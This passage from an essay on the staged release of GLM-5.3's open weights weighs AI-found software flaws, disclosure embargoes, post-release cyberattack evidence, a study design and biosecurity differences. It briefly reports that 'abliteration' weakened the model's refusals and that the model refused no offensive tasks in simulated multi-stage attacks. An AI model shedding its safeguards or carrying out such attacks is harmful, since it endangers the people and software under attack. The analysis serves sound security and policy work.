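All three discoveries expose weaknesses without fixing them, and attackers can use them too. "Abliteration", a technique that builds on the discovery about a single direction, weakened GLM-5.3's refusals in Anthropic's tests while the model could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari. Defenders benefit indirectly, because developers who know that refusals are shallow can stop relying on them.

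Outsiders have also used models to find flaws in other software. Thinking Machines cites the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American military research agency DARPA, with the help of a model the team had fine-tuned to find and fix vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) relayed one developer's unverified claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that closed models would not work on.

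Zhipu's Security Disclosure Ledger, a public list of flaws that its GLM models have helped to find, contains much larger numbers. By noze's reading, four outside organisations submitted 86 percent of the 2,436 findings. The security company Clouditera submitted 1,364, and the security firm nsfocus and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted the rest of that share. But noze's figures do not show whether these groups ran downloaded weights or used Zhipu's hosted service, so they do not show how many flaws were found because the weights were public.

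Closed models have produced an even longer list of flaws. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 in 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Finding flaws in public code therefore does not require public weights. Public weights matter more for private code, which a bank or a defence contractor may refuse to send to any outside provider. Flaws in private code rarely appear on public lists.

### What two weeks could do for the flaws in Zhipu's ledger

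Zhipu opened the ledger on 14 August, the day it announced GLM-5.3. The 2,436 findings covered 269 projects, including the Linux kernel, and the ledger listed 1,097 of the findings as critical or high in severity. When noze read it on 18 August, Zhipu had disclosed 53, or about 2 percent. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the people who know about a flaw keep the details private, usually while somebody prepares a fix.

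Neither noze nor the launch coverage in Axios and eWeek reports how many findings maintainers had confirmed or fixed. The 53 disclosures do not show how many flaws were fixed, since a flaw under embargo may already have a fix and a disclosed one may not. Some findings may also have been false alarms. noze cites an earlier search by the CyberGym researchers that produced 759 crashes but, after manual checks, only nine confirmed new flaws. Zhipu may have filtered its list much more carefully, but the total does not show whether it did.

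The embargo may also have lost much of its value once the weights were public. In April, in the oss-security mailing list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat argued that people should treat flaws found by AI as "already publicly known", because a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question. If he is right, somebody who downloaded GLM-5.3 could rediscover many of the embargoed flaws by pointing it at the same code. Others might have found some of them even before the release, because GLM-5.2 was already public and Zhipu was selling access to GLM-5.3.

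The time limits that security researchers set themselves show how short two weeks is. Dahlman (2026) gave the limit for the mailing lists in the same discussion. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects, described his own limit and said his team's processes were "bursting at the seams". The security company VulnCheck summarised Anthropic's policy.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
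| Zhipu's delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights | 11 to 14 days |
| Longest embargo on the lists Dahlman described | 14 days |
| Anthropic's wait after a patch before it publishes details | 45 days |
| Longest embargo in Stanley's projects | 90 days |
| Anthropic's usual window before it publishes a flaw | 90 days |

Two weeks can be enough to fix a few urgent flaws if their maintainers respond at once, but it is far too short for two thousand. A fix also protects nobody until people install it, and the 45-day wait presumably exists to give them time. By that standard, users of a program whose maintainer issued a fix on 14 August would have had until 28 September to install it, a month after Zhipu announced that the weights were available. The 45 days are a rule of thumb, and organisations with old or delicate equipment may take much longer.

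A fix that users haven't installed can help attackers, because the change to the code shows them where the flaw is, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits demonstrated. A short delay that produces a burst of patches just before the weights are released could therefore leave some users worse off for a while.

The two weeks could still have had other uses, such as testing safeguards and helping security firms prepare detection rules. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, according to Axios, but it could have done that without holding back the weights.

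### What a longer head start produced

Defenders had more than two weeks before an open-weight model reached GLM-5.3's level. Anthropic has used its restricted Mythos Preview and other Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software. Its public dashboard shows most clearly what defenders did in the period that AISI described.

By 2 November the models had produced almost 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about 12 percent of those reported.

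The same dashboard had listed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May. Maintainers therefore patched about 45 flaws every two weeks between May and November, while the number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. GLM-5.3's weights came out during that period, when fewer than 629 of the flaws had a known patch.

These figures probably understate how useful the head start was. Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, maintainers may fix the worst ones first, and some of the reports were only days old in November. One patch to a widely used library also does more good than fifty to obscure programs. But the figures show that defenders lacked more than time. Anthropic says that human checking limits how fast it can report flaws, and volunteers maintain much of the software that needs repair.

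A developer that delays a release to help defenders should therefore pay for some of the repairs. It could hire engineers to write and test fixes, or at least propose a patch for each flaw it reports, as another contributor asked in the discussion that Stanley joined. Another month of delay may achieve little if the model only finds more flaws than anyone can repair.

### Attacks after the weights came out

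GLM-5.3's model card on Hugging Face has shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely so the model can run on cheaper hardware. These figures indicate interest but don't count users or attackers, because one person can download a model many times and most users mean no harm.

The security firm Irregular has since found that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In a separate, slightly different assessment, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. Like CAISI's and Anthropic's results, these come from laboratory tests and don't measure how often criminals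 succeed.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, but it relied on Kimi K3's July results, which GLM-5.3 has clearly surpassed.

Counting real attacks before and after the release would not settle the argument, because attackers were already using AI more and any rise in September could have been part of that trend. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that many AI-written exploits in real attacks were still poor. In July, the security company Sysdig described what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. In the week Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, before the weights were out, researchers at Dream said that attackers had used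 open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

Even a perfect estimate of the harm from GLM-5.3's release would not show the effect of the delay. Suppose that attacks rose from 100 a month before the release to 130 afterwards, and that the release caused ten of the extra 30. To learn what the delay achieved, a researcher would also need to know how many extra attacks a month the same weights would have caused if Zhipu had published them on 14 August. The observed figures are consistent with 15, in which case the delay helped, and with ten, in which case it only postponed the harm.

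Comparing many delayed releases with many immediate ones could also be misleading, because developers are most likely to delay the models that worry them. Attacks might therefore rise more after delayed releases even if every delay helped.

### A study that could measure the effect of delay

Researchers could avoid these problems by tracking individual flaws instead of whole models. Before publishing the weights, a developer would have its model search widely used software and make a sealed list of the flaws it could exploit. Anthropic's dashboard already publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which would work as a seal because outsiders can check the details against it later.

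The researchers would divide the list into flaws that only the new model can exploit and flaws that older public models could already exploit. Well before the release, they would set up decoy servers containing both kinds and record attacks on them. If attacks on the first group rose from 40 to 70 a month after publication, while attacks on the second rose from 40 to 50, the release would probably account for about 20 of the extra monthly attacks, because the general growth in AI-assisted hacking should affect both groups.

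To measure how much six more weeks' notice helps defenders, the developer would report equally serious flaws to maintainers in random order, giving some maintainers eight weeks before the weights were released and others two. The random order need not be unfair to anyone, because reviewers cannot process thousands of findings at once and most reports have to wait anyway. The researchers would then compare how many flaws in each group had fixes, how many exposed machines had installed them, and how many machines had been broken into.

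The result could overstate how much early notice helps society as a whole, because attackers who find one flaw fixed may move to another. It would also represent spies less well than criminals, because decoys mostly attract criminals who scan the whole internet, while spies choose particular targets.

Developers of closed models could add their own records. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts real attacks involving AI by technique. A similar analysis before and after an open release could show whether known attackers stopped using hosted models, but not what they did next.

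### Why biology is different

Delay can work in cybersecurity because defenders can use the time to remove the weakness. A browser maker can write a fix in days and send it to most of its users soon afterwards. There is no similarly quick fix for a new virus. Scientists have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, and health services then have to give it to millions of people, which takes many months even in an emergency.

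Screening DNA orders is perhaps the closest biological equivalent of a software patch. A company that makes synthetic DNA compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, so the defence works well only if nearly all suppliers screen. Governments would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, pass laws, inspect companies, and deal with machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. Delaying the release of a model's weights by two weeks would make no difference to this work, and a four-month delay would make very little.

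Open weights also help defenders less in biology than in software. Finding a software flaw is the first step towards both exploiting and repairing it, but instructions for making a virus more infectious do not include a treatment. Nobody could vet every organisation that has a computer network to defend, whereas far fewer laboratories study dangerous pathogens, and regulators already know many of them. Gated access could therefore give biologists most of what they need.

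The developer of a model with dangerous biological abilities would have to wait for a defence to exist, rather than for a set date. For example, it might have to wait until almost every DNA supplier screens its orders, which could take years. Supporters of open weights could reasonably call such a wait a ban on that model. Filtering the dangerous material out of the training data would avoid the wait, if it works as well in a frontier model as it has in small ones.
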